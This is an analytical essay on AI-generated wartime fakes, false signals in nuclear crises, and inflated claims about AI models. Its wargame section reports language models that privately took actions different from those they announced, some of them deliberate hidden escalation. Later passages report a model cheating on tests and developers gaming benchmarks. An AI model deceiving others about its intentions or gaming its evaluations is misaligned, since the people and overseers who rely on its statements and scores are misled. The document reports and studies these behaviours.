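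Many of these videos were recognizable as fakes because they showed physically impossible things. In a video set in the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, a Russian soldier appeared improbably large and then vanished. In another, a flag melted into a roof. In the Dobropillya video, the flag suddenly jumped as though reattached to the pole by its other edge. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, said compression or sensor errors could not explain the jump. A June 2025 video of missile trucks driving out of an Iranian mountain showed rocks moving by themselves.

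Forgers are learning to hide such errors. ISW found that they pan, zoom and cut quickly so that the generated soldier is visible only briefly. They also mix authentic flag-raisings with fake ones in a single montage. Saliba noted that many of the 2025 fakes showed attacks at night, which makes them harder to verify. ISW also warns that commercial detection software is failing to flag suspected AI footage more often.

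Satellite pictures can show whether a fire or a crater exists, but forgers can fake them. ISW expects Russian sources to start making fake satellite imagery, because users of an AI feature in Google Earth got around its terms of use and fabricated military sites. An account on X posed as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, using its stolen logos to post fake pictures of burning Qatari oil facilities. The company had already announced in February that it had no account on X.

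Chatbots were a poor substitute for these methods. When users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, about the missile trucks, it repeatedly answered that the video was real and cited reports by Reuters and Newsweek.

The table shows how long several fakes circulated before investigators publicly exposed them. The exposure dates come from the reports that describe them. Someone may have spotted a fake earlier, so each time shown is an upper limit.

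| Fake | First known appearance | Public exposure | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph front page | May 11, 2025 | May 16, 2025 | Five days |
| Tehran Times radar image | February 28, 2026, or later | March 9 | Nine days |
| Burning aircraft carrier | March 1, 2026 | March 12 | Eleven days |
| Oversized soldier in Bilyi Kolodyaz | July 27, 2026 | July 28 | One day |
| Artillery strike in Druzhkivka | November 15, 2026 | November 17 | Two days |
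| Damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge | November 17, 2026 | November 17 | Hours |

The clip supposedly showed the result of a Ukrainian drone attack that day on the bridge connecting Russia to occupied Crimea. Lead Stories ran it through two online tools. Both detected AI, and one identified the generator as Google's.

All of these gaps are much shorter than the two and a half years it took American intelligence to see through Khrushchev's missile boast. But a fake gets most of its views early, and Jones told Ward that corrections seldom reach as many people as the original. The figures in these investigations, from the BBC's 100 million views to ISW's 35 videos, cover only the fakes that somebody noticed, so crude fakes are probably overrepresented.

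### Real footage called fake

People also falsely accused real displays of being AI-made. On March 13, 2026, the office of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a low-quality video while rumors spread that he was dead. Viewers thought they saw six fingers on one hand, once a familiar sign of AI. Netanyahu released several more videos as proof of life, but the speculation continued, according to Ward. Earlier in the war, Netanyahu's account had published a synthetic video with an AI-generated voice speaking Farsi, a language he does not speak. That may have made the suspicion easier to believe.

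Iran's government had a similar problem. After Iran named a new supreme leader, The New York Times published a photograph of huge crowds in Tehran, and an account on X claimed it was AI-generated. Tuquero confirmed that a photojournalist had taken it. The photograph was real evidence of the kind the government wanted people to see, but the fakes in circulation gave doubters a reason to reject it. In the worked example, too, strong senders are the ones who lose credibility when faking becomes easy.

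After the Minab school attack, social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction, and for hours Grok kept labelling it as old. EBU reports that the photograph was genuine, and that journalists from several broadcasters had worked together to locate the school using satellite imagery and eyewitness videos.

On July 18, 2026, Russia's military accused Ukraine of publishing an AI-made video of a flag in Kostyantynivka, a city both sides were fighting over, according to Lenta.ru's *ВСУ уличили в публикации созданных ИИ фейков о Константиновке* (2026). The accusation rests on a statement by the Russian command in that sector. It may be true, but the command would also benefit from dismissing real footage of a Ukrainian flag as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

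### Who was bluffing

In the models, a sender deliberately makes a display to influence a rival, but many of the fakes in these wars had no such sender.

The people who made these displays often just wanted an audience. Some large platforms pay accounts whose posts get enough views, and experts told the BBC that these payments were one likely motive. An account called Daily Iran Military grew from just over 700,000 followers on X to 1.4 million in six days of June 2025. It had no obvious ties to Tehran, and nobody could say who ran it. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst who tracks wartime fakes, told Tuquero that some accounts change their identity to suit the latest crisis. Such accounts would presumably exaggerate the strength of whichever side drew more clicks.

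Outsiders sometimes invent weapons for a country that never claimed them. In late November 2026, a clip purportedly showing new Ukrainian drones slashing an animal carcass with blades passed 3.6 million views. According to *Fake videos show Ukraine drones with terrifying blades* (Cook, 2026), the clip apparently came from a Poland-based video channel that makes AI content about futuristic drones, and other accounts added the claim that the technology was Ukrainian. The idea had precedents. The United States has used a version of its Hellfire missile with pop-out blades, and in April the head of an intelligence firm posted a clip of a bladed drone flying through a mannequin.

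A Russian analyst who mistook the clip for an official Ukrainian display would have drawn the wrong conclusion whether or not they thought the weapon was real. An analyst who decided the drones did not exist would have wrongly concluded that Ukraine's government was bluffing. Ukraine could then find it harder to convince Russia of a real new weapon.

Governments were more often shown to have spread fakes than to have made them. Investigators established that Iranian state media, an Iranian embassy and the Russian Defense Ministry all published AI-made material. In most cases, investigators did not identify who had generated it or show that a government had ordered it. An official repost is still informative, because the government has chosen to stand behind the claim and can lose credibility if it proves false. The flag video on the Defense Ministry's channel is therefore much stronger evidence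 of what Moscow wants others to believe than the same video on a blogger's channel, though it is still poor evidence of who holds the town.

### False reports that reach the top

The Russian flag videos are also aimed at the army's own chain of command. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, a Ukrainian corps commander, said in June 2026 that Russian officers had already reported capturing Kostyantynivka and were looking for evidence to support the report, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia fakes Kostiantynivka capture as reality* (2026). On this account, the videos protect officers who have already made false reports to their superiors.

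One of the Financial Times's sources said a claim passes from the unit to a colonel, then to the generals, the General Staff and finally Putin. By then the troops may already be retreating, but their next orders are based on the belief that they hold the place and can move on to another objective. The source said that was why "Stalin shot people for doing this". People familiar with the Kremlin blamed Putin's demand for breakthroughs whatever the consequences.

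The hiring evidence suggests why fake videos would hurt an honest commander. Suppose ten brigades are each ordered to take a town by the end of the month. Two succeed, and five of the other eight send in fake videos, so their general receives seven flag videos, only two of them genuine. A commander who truthfully reports failure now looks worse than five others who did no better, and has a strong reason to fake a video next month.

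Some commanders tried to stop the fakes. A source that covers Russia's northern forces claimed that their commander dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of its battalion commanders on about July 30, days after the video from Bilyi Kolodyaz appeared. Several pro-war Russian bloggers mocked the fakes. Yet about a week after the video, the Defense Ministry announced that Russia had taken the village, while Ukraine's General Staff said Russian troops were 10 kilometers away. If the source and the General Staff are both right, the army punished officers over the video, but the ministry still made the false claim that the video was meant to support.

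It is hard to tell how much Putin believes. ISW sees the exaggerated claims as a deliberate effort to make a Russian victory look inevitable, which implies that somebody at the top knows they are false, but the sources in the NV summary describe a leadership that acts on them. Both may be true, since a leader can order propaganda and still have no reliable way to find out where it departs from the facts. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to correct false claims. The evidence that false reports shaped real orders is only suggestive because it comes from unnamed people, but it is the most direct evidence from these wars that faked successes affected a military decision, in this case one made by the side that faked them. A false written report would have led to the same orders, so AI probably made the lie easier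 to defend but did not cause it.

### Did any rival government change a decision?

None of these investigations documents a rival government that attacked, held back, conceded or rearmed because of an AI-made display, but four episodes come close enough to examine.

A fake video of a burning American aircraft carrier reached President Trump while the United States was at war. By his own account, which is the only evidence of how the check went, he called his generals and did nothing more. The answer was easy to get because the ship was American. The case shows that a fake can take up a leader's attention during a war, but not that he would have acted on it without checking.

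In July 2026 Russia took a false claim directly to Trump. On July 3 Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and exaggerated Russian advances in Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four videos of flags there that were suspected or assessed to be AI-altered. On July 4, according to Putin's aide Yuriy Ushakov, Putin stressed the capture of the city in a call with Trump and said that Ukraine's European partners had a false picture of the front. Trump was a more promising target for this claim than for the one about the carrier, because the troops were not American. But ISW's report describes the Kremlin's aims and offers no evidence that the call changed American policy. Even if it had, Putin's word might have mattered more than the videos.

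Indonesia, a customer rather than a rival, is the strongest candidate for a country whose decisions the disinformation campaign influenced. According to the corrected report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Chinese embassy officials reportedly tried to talk Indonesia out of buying Rafales and failed. In October 2025, Indonesia confirmed that it would buy 42 Chinese J-10s. Its defense ministry had said earlier that it would consider reports of the J-10's performance against India, some of which may have come from the campaign.

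There are good reasons to doubt that fakes decided Indonesia's purchase of the J-10. Indonesia appears to have been considering the plane since mid-2024, almost a year before the fighting, according to Fulcrum's *Why did Indonesia decide to buy China's J-10 fighter jet*. Each J-10 costs $30 million to $40 million, less than half the price of a Rafale. According to the article, the J-10's reportedly excellent performance may have sped up the decision, but that reputation was partly deserved, since even the French air force chief accepted that India had lost a Rafale.

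Indonesia also kept its French order. According to EurAsian Times, when reports of the losses raised questions in Jakarta about the $8.1 billion deal, the legislator Dave Laksono replied that unverified claims from a war zone could not be the only basis for judging a weapon. A photo caption in the Lowy Institute's *Prabowo in Paris* (2026) places six Rafales at a handover ceremony in Jakarta on May 18, 2026. Asia Times lists 48 Turkish fighters among Indonesia's other planned purchases and remarks on the country's apparent resilience to foreign influence. Since Indonesia buys from several countries, it probably did not need a fake to persuade it to buy from China too. The commission's correction also removed AI images from its account of the Chinese campaign, so even if the campaign were proven to have influenced Indonesia, that would not be an effect of AI.

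French officials had to defend the Rafale's reputation. Bellanger said that the countries that had bought the plane "asked themselves questions". Pakistan's claims and the real loss would probably have forced France to respond even without any fakes, and the available reports do not separate the effect of the fakes from that of the claims and the loss.

Clearer cases may be lacking because most of these fakes concerned losses that the rival could count for itself. A fake of the sender's own arsenal is harder for a rival to dismiss. For example, an Israeli analyst could not disprove the video of missile trucks leaving an Iranian mountain by counting anything in Israel. Moving rocks in the video showed that it was fake, but to disprove a better fake, the analyst would have needed intelligence from inside Iran.

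Government records that would show whether a fake changed a decision are still secret and may stay so for decades. A government that had acted on a fake would also have little reason to admit it. Public evidence so far shows that AI-made displays reached very large audiences and at least one head of state, but nobody has yet shown that they changed a rival government's decisions.

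## Wargames and scenarios on false signals in a crisis

No public record shows an AI-made display changing a rival government's decision, so the argument that fakes could help start a nuclear war rests on simulations, invented scenarios and a few past scares. None of these shows a fake leading to an attack.

### How a fake could lead to a first strike

For a fake to cause a first strike, four things would have to happen.

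1. A false display, such as a video of missile launchers leaving their base, reaches an analyst or a leader.
2. It fits what they already fear, so they take it seriously.
3. They have less time to decide than they need to check it.
4. They conclude that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

A fake is far more dangerous in the middle of a crisis than before one, because leaders already think an attack is more likely. Suppose that during a crisis a leader thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival is preparing to launch, then sees a video that is ten times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing as if it is not. The probability rises to about 34%. On a quiet day, if the leader put the chance at one in a million, the same video would raise it only to about one in 100,000.

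Now suppose the leader's country would suffer losses of 100 if the rival struck first, but only 30 if the leader struck first, because that would destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground. At a 34% chance of a rival strike, waiting has an expected loss of 34, so a leader who counted only the country's own losses would attack. If enough of the rival's missiles would survive to raise the losses from striking first to 80, the same leader would wait. Striking first here means attacking a rival that seems about to strike, unlike preventive action.

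A leader who knows how easy such videos are to make might consider this one only twice as likely to appear before a real attack as when no attack is coming. The probability then rises to about 10%, and the leader waits in both cases. As in the missile-video example, observers who know that faking is easy also give less weight to genuine evidence.

### The 1983 alarm and the minutes available

In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and later said that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. The report did not look like the attack that Soviet planners feared, but a forger would try to make a false signal match it.

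The 1983 false alarm was not a bluff, since the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches, but it shows how little time there is to check a warning. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that American and Russian forces can both "launch on warning", meaning that they can fire as soon as they detect incoming missiles. An American intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. Peter W. Singer, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which get much closer before sensors detect them, could cut that to less than ten.

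Dumbacher's most specific concern is how officials judge a warning in those minutes. American officials try to confirm a warning with satellite data, but they may also look at foreign leaders' recent statements, foreign news and social media, so a fake video could make a false alarm look real. The video would have to appear during the alarm, and outsiders would not normally know that one was under way. That coincidence is more likely in a war like the one with Iran in 2026, when fakes were already widespread.

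Dumbacher also worries that AI inside the warning system might report an attack that is not happening. Engineers would have to train such a system on missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic data, because the only nuclear attacks in history were on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People with average familiarity with AI also tend to defer to it rather than check for errors. But Chatham House points out that AI might recognize patterns faster than people can, and so give leaders more time.

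Hurried leaders may also settle too early on one course of action. Singer notes that American officials made many of their most dangerous proposals in the first days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. Dumbacher suggests setting aside time for intelligence staff to check the evidence before a president can launch a first strike. The United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack, so Dumbacher thinks it can put accuracy before speed. A country that doubted its weapons would survive an attack would find this advice harder to follow.

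### Lin's three scenarios

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, describes three imagined crises in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). One involves Taiwan, another is a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and the third is a crisis in Europe triggered by a NATO exercise. According to Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, AI in these scenarios shapes what leaders perceive, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear powers use to communicate their intentions.

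In each setting, people already have a reason to fear an attack. Dumbacher gives the example of an American leader who, after watching a deepfake, mistakes a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. North Korea might expect to lose its small arsenal if it waited. The European scenario has a precedent in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Historians still argue over how frightened Soviet leaders were.

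In extracts published in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk* (2026), Lin writes that analysts must treat plausible but false leads as potentially meaningful, so a flood of them uses up the analysts' time. This can happen even if nobody believes any particular fake. Suppose six analysts each need 20 minutes to check a clip, and 60 clips arrive in an hour. The analysts can check only 18 of them in that hour, and somebody still has to brief the leader without knowing whether the other 42 include genuine evidence.

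Slovic and Lin (2026) write in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Lin also writes that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. The wars of 2025 and 2026 offer little support for this claim, since investigators did not show that fakes outweighed secret intelligence in any government's assessment.

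### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to finish a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Most bluffs in the earlier sections exaggerated the sender's own strength, but this one falsely attributed a weapon to the enemy. Ukrainian advances were threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro River, according to *Six Days in October*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

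| Date | Russia | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 23 | State media report the bomb, and the defense minister calls four NATO counterparts | The United States, Britain and France call the claim "transparently false" |
| October 24 | A general says Russian forces are preparing to operate amid radiation | NATO's secretary general warns that Russia may be planning a false-flag attack |
| October 26 | Putin repeats the claim and oversees an annual nuclear drill | India's defense minister tells Russia that neither side should use nuclear weapons |
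| October 27 | Putin says using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no sense | The American defense secretary threatens a "very significant response" to nuclear use |
| October 28 | A diplomat gives the last explicit warning | |

None of the three Western governments believed Russia's claim about the bomb, but it still alarmed them because they wondered why Russia was making it. A government planning to use a nuclear weapon might want an excuse ready. President Biden said on October 25 that he did not know whether it was a false-flag operation. William Burns, then the CIA's director, later said there had been a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons that autumn, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*. A false signal can therefore frighten governments that don't believe it, because the lie is evidence about the liar's plans.

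Polina Sinovets argues that Putin was trying to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies so that the troops could escape. Sinovets thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CSIS finds the intimidation theory weaker than some others because Russia made no clear threats or demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. CSIS thinks the evidence better fits Russia preparing to use a nuclear weapon, or Russian officials sincerely believing their claim about the bomb. It also considers whether Russia wanted to frighten its own public or distract attention from something else.

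Russian troops completed their withdrawal on November 9. That fits Sinovets's account, but it doesn't show that the claims protected them.

The episode hardly depended on AI, although Drollette writes that Sinovets's article describes Putin using deepfakes and other disinformation. According to CSIS, Russia made its case through phone calls, speeches, a briefing and a letter to the United Nations. Slovenia's government said that one photograph the Russian foreign ministry offered as evidence was an old Slovenian picture.

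The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy, including an effort to get India and China to oppose nuclear use. American officials later said this pressure helped deter Putin. CSIS warns that bomber patrols, alerts or missile tests would have been riskier, because if Russian leaders sincerely feared a plot, these moves might have seemed to confirm it.

In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons. French, British and Ukrainian officials quickly rejected the accusation, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026). Repeating such claims probably makes them less frightening, but it gives rivals a reason to ignore a later, genuine warning.

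### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied what happens when rivals say one thing and do another. He had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. The three models he used, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, have all since been superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

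On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They remembered recent turns most clearly. Occasionally, the game replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

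The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, but only 50% for Gemini.

| Level of Claude's move | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Its rivals did not adjust, although they could see the pattern in their record of past turns. In most of this deception, Claude made its next move sound milder than it was, which is the opposite of bluffing and resembles the behavior of the strong state that feigns weakness in Slantchev's model.

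Opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. It usually announced moderate moves and carried them out, so opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of these games against other models, although it had more nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight.

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 had several times made threats that went further than its actions. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had made the same mistake as an observer who sees a rival bluff repeatedly and assumes it will never act. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 deliberately exploited its reputation.

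The accident rule made another misreading look worse than it was. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which was close to that forecast. The accident rule then turned the warning into all-out war.

The models also misread each other's motives. GPT-5.2 saw Claude repeatedly go further than it had announced and attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning shows it was often deliberate. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

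Accidents are the closest thing in the game to a false display, because they made a player look more aggressive to its rival than it was. They happened in 86% of the games. After one of its own accidents, Gemini reasoned that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use that mistaken belief to hold on to territory.

Displays of nuclear force rarely made a rival back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a player made a move at the nuclear level, and 18% of the time once nuclear weapons had been used.

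### What model-against-model play can show

Payne's games show how current AI systems might interpret a rival's signals, which matters if governments ask such systems for advice. They also give researchers a full written record of why each player believed or disbelieved the other, which real crises seldom provide. Payne thinks such simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises, but only if researchers check them against what people do.

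The evidence so far suggests that people behave differently from the models. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, whereas both Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that people have never faced enough pressure to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

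The instructions may have encouraged some of this behavior. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The study also had few games. The finding that GPT-5.2 changed its behavior under time pressure rests on 12 games against other models, and because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

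RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* accepts that the models readily used nuclear weapons against each other but says the results offer limited insight into real escalation. Singer thinks such studies test the wrong danger, because no political leader would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That objection does not affect the finding that rivals misread each other's signals, since human leaders can misread them too.

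The game's greatest limitation for studying easily made fakes is that players could not fabricate evidence. They could lie about their next move, but their rivals always saw the move itself. The game therefore tests false promises and threats, but not how a player would respond to a convincing video of an attack that never happened.

No published wargame appears to have shown synthetic media to human players and compared their decisions with those of players who did not see it. The nearest games test AI advice. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations. If leaders treated suspicious videos the same way, fakes would slow them down, which is the opposite of what Lin and Dumbacher fear. But a leader with only ten minutes to decide could not take the extra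 time that the players did.

### How confused voters weaken a democracy's threats

Fakes can also affect a crisis by confusing the public, even if they never reach the decision makers. Many scholars think democracies have an advantage in crisis bargaining because leaders' fear that voters will punish them ties their hands, in Fearon's sense. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, argue that a media environment full of false and sensational material erodes this advantage, because voters have to know what their leader did before they can punish it.

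Suppose a leader is considering an empty threat that has a 60% chance of working. Success would be worth 10, while failure would force the leader to back down and lose 20 in public support. The expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 8, so the leader does not bluff. If confusion, or a claim that the retreat never happened, lets the leader escape punishment half the time, the expected loss falls to 4 and the bluff is worth making. Rivals who understand this will trust the next threat less, even if it is sincere.

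Morse and Pratt expect autocracies to suffer less, because they already control what their people see and can use the same methods on foreign publics. A weak autocracy could therefore gain by making a stronger democracy's threats less believable, without exaggerating its own strength.

The argument depends on how much false material changes people's minds, and Morse and Pratt acknowledge that some studies find little or no effect. Scholars also disagree about how much leaders fear punishment for backing down. The loss of credibility may even have a benefit, since threats that are costly to back down from raise the risk of war in Fearon's games. A leader may find it easier to end a confrontation if the public cannot tell who won.

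### How deception can steady deterrence

Better fakes can also make a first strike less attractive. In 2018, Edward Geist, a nuclear security researcher at RAND, worried that AI surveillance might convince a country that its weapons were vulnerable and so give it "itchier trigger fingers" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018). More recently, Geist has argued that AI may also improve deception and become a "fog of war machine" that keeps nuclear deterrence working, as described in Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025).

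An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy nearly every weapon the other side has. If the target has 40 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 98% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 40 is about 45%. If decoys and false radio traffic lower the chance for each launcher to 90%, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 1.5%, and on average four survive. In the example at the start of this section, a leader who expected heavy retaliation waited even after seeing the video.

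So the effect of a fake depends on what it makes the rival believe. A weak nuclear state may want to use decoys that hide its real missiles, because they make attacking those missiles riskier and don't harm stability as long as they don't look like preparations to fire. A fake that suggests an imminent attack makes waiting seem riskier to the rival. Geist's argument gives little reassurance about false alarms, since a leader who believes that missiles are already on their way is not asking whether a disarming strike would work.

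Lonergan doubts that AI will have a single effect on deterrence. For instance, better information about an adversary can prevent misjudgments, but the speed of AI-enabled weapons can make it harder for a state to show that it will hold back if its rival complies.

### Sensors that fakes cannot reach

Nuclear-armed governments have a strong defense against fake videos because they do not need videos to detect an attack. Early warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches and ground radars track missiles in flight, and a clip on social media affects neither. The United States looks for confirmation from more than one kind of sensor, so a forger would have to produce false readings on both satellites and radars.

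A good sensor can cancel the effect of a convincing fake. In the earlier example, a leader put the chance of an attack at 34% after seeing a video of launchers leaving their base. Suppose satellite photographs of the base would reveal real preparations 90% of the time and never show preparations that were not happening. If a satellite passes over and finds nothing, the probability falls back to 5%, where it was before the video. But if the next pass is six hours away, the leader may have to decide without it.

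Sensors can show whether missiles are flying, but not whether a rival's leader has decided to fire them or whether Ukraine has a dirty bomb in a warehouse. Satellites and radars can also be wrong, as in 1983. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that AI systems that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as those that analyze images or help plan missions, can amplify the effects of other information that shapes nuclear decisions.

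Leaders watch public media too. President Trump called his generals about the burning aircraft carrier after a video reached him outside the intelligence system, and the call quickly settled the matter. Dumbacher points out that leaders may be more inclined to believe what they see on their own devices than what they learn from an intelligence assessment. American law lets a president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

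The danger is probably greatest between neighbors with short missile flight times and few sensors. Neither India nor Pakistan has a network of early warning satellites like those of the United States and Russia, and a missile could travel between them within minutes. Singer notes that both Pakistani and American leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online. Pakistan's foreign minister quoted the forged Telegraph page five days after the 2025 ceasefire. If fake evidence of an attack had arrived five days earlier, his government would have had far less time to find out that it was false.

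## Claims about frontier AI compared with independent tests

Satellites and radar cannot measure what an AI model can do, so rivals who cannot run a model themselves have to judge it from what its developer presents, such as demonstrations, cost figures and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Since 2025, government institutes and research groups have tested many models, and their results can be compared with the developers' claims.

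### Costumes and borrowed models

In December 2018 the state television channel Russia-24 presented a man talking and dancing in a robot costume as a real robot called Boris, in footage from a technology forum for schoolchildren. Russian journalists wondered why Boris had no visible sensors and made so many unnecessary movements, and a photograph then showed a human neck inside the casing. The costume sold for about 250,000 rubles, less than $4,000 at the time. The forum's organizers had reportedly never presented it as a machine, so the channel may have made a mistake.

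A chatbot is easier to impersonate than a robot, because users see only the text it returns. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small American startup, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said it was a version of Meta's free Llama 3.1 model, trained to notice and correct its own mistakes, and published scores higher than those of leading commercial models on several benchmarks.

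Shumer had also released the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so others could run it on their own computers. In less than a week, they found that it fell well short of the published scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but users found signs that its answers came from Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data and hosted the private version, denied this and later blamed a bug in the scoring code for some of the inflated results. Outsiders never settled what had been running on the private server.

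### Accurate scores that mislead

A developer can also mislead observers without falsifying scores, for example by training the model on the test's own questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorized the answers to 30% of the questions in a public test. It will score 72% on that test (30% from memory, plus 60% of the other 70%), but only 60% on new questions. Training on test questions can also happen by accident, because they circulate on the web, where developers collect training text. *GLM-5.3*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls the deliberate version "benchmaxxing".

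Some benchmarks are also poor tests. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed eight, judged one sound and three flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models can get correct answers by cheating, as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did when the security company Irregular tested it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

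Developers can also choose which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking, anyone can type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on two million of these contests and found that a few large developers could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

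Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score. If luck in which voters and opponents each variant meets gives its score a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 20 points too high on average. The best score is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.0 with 27. A competitor with an equally good model and only one entry would beat the published score one time in 28.

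If observers had known how many variants a developer tried, they could have subtracted the expected gain from its score, as the receiver does in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model of exaggerated reports. The Arena did not disclose the number, so observers could not tell whether to subtract 20 points or none.

Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. Singh and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten variants adds about 100 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, probably far more than luck alone would cause. But the variant voters like best is not necessarily the most capable. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the Arena, while the version Meta released later ranked 32nd.

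Large developers also had the advantage of more Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) together received less than 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

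Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. The Arena's organizers disputed some of the researchers' findings. The researchers proposed that the Arena publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. In the example, choosing among three variants would cut the unearned gain from 20 points to about eight.

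### Imitation and ability

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid.

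A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, really can do what it demonstrates. If it can break into a computer network, it threatens the network's owner regardless of where it learned to do so. But its performance is weaker evidence of whether its developer could have built it alone or could build the next one.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, can make a forecast of that developer's progress wrong even when every test result is right. Suppose a leading developer advances one step a month, and an imitator that distills its model stays six steps behind. If the leader cuts off access and the imitator can advance only half a step a month on its own, the gap grows from six steps to 12 in a year. An observer who thought the imitator had been progressing independently would have expected the gap to stay at six.

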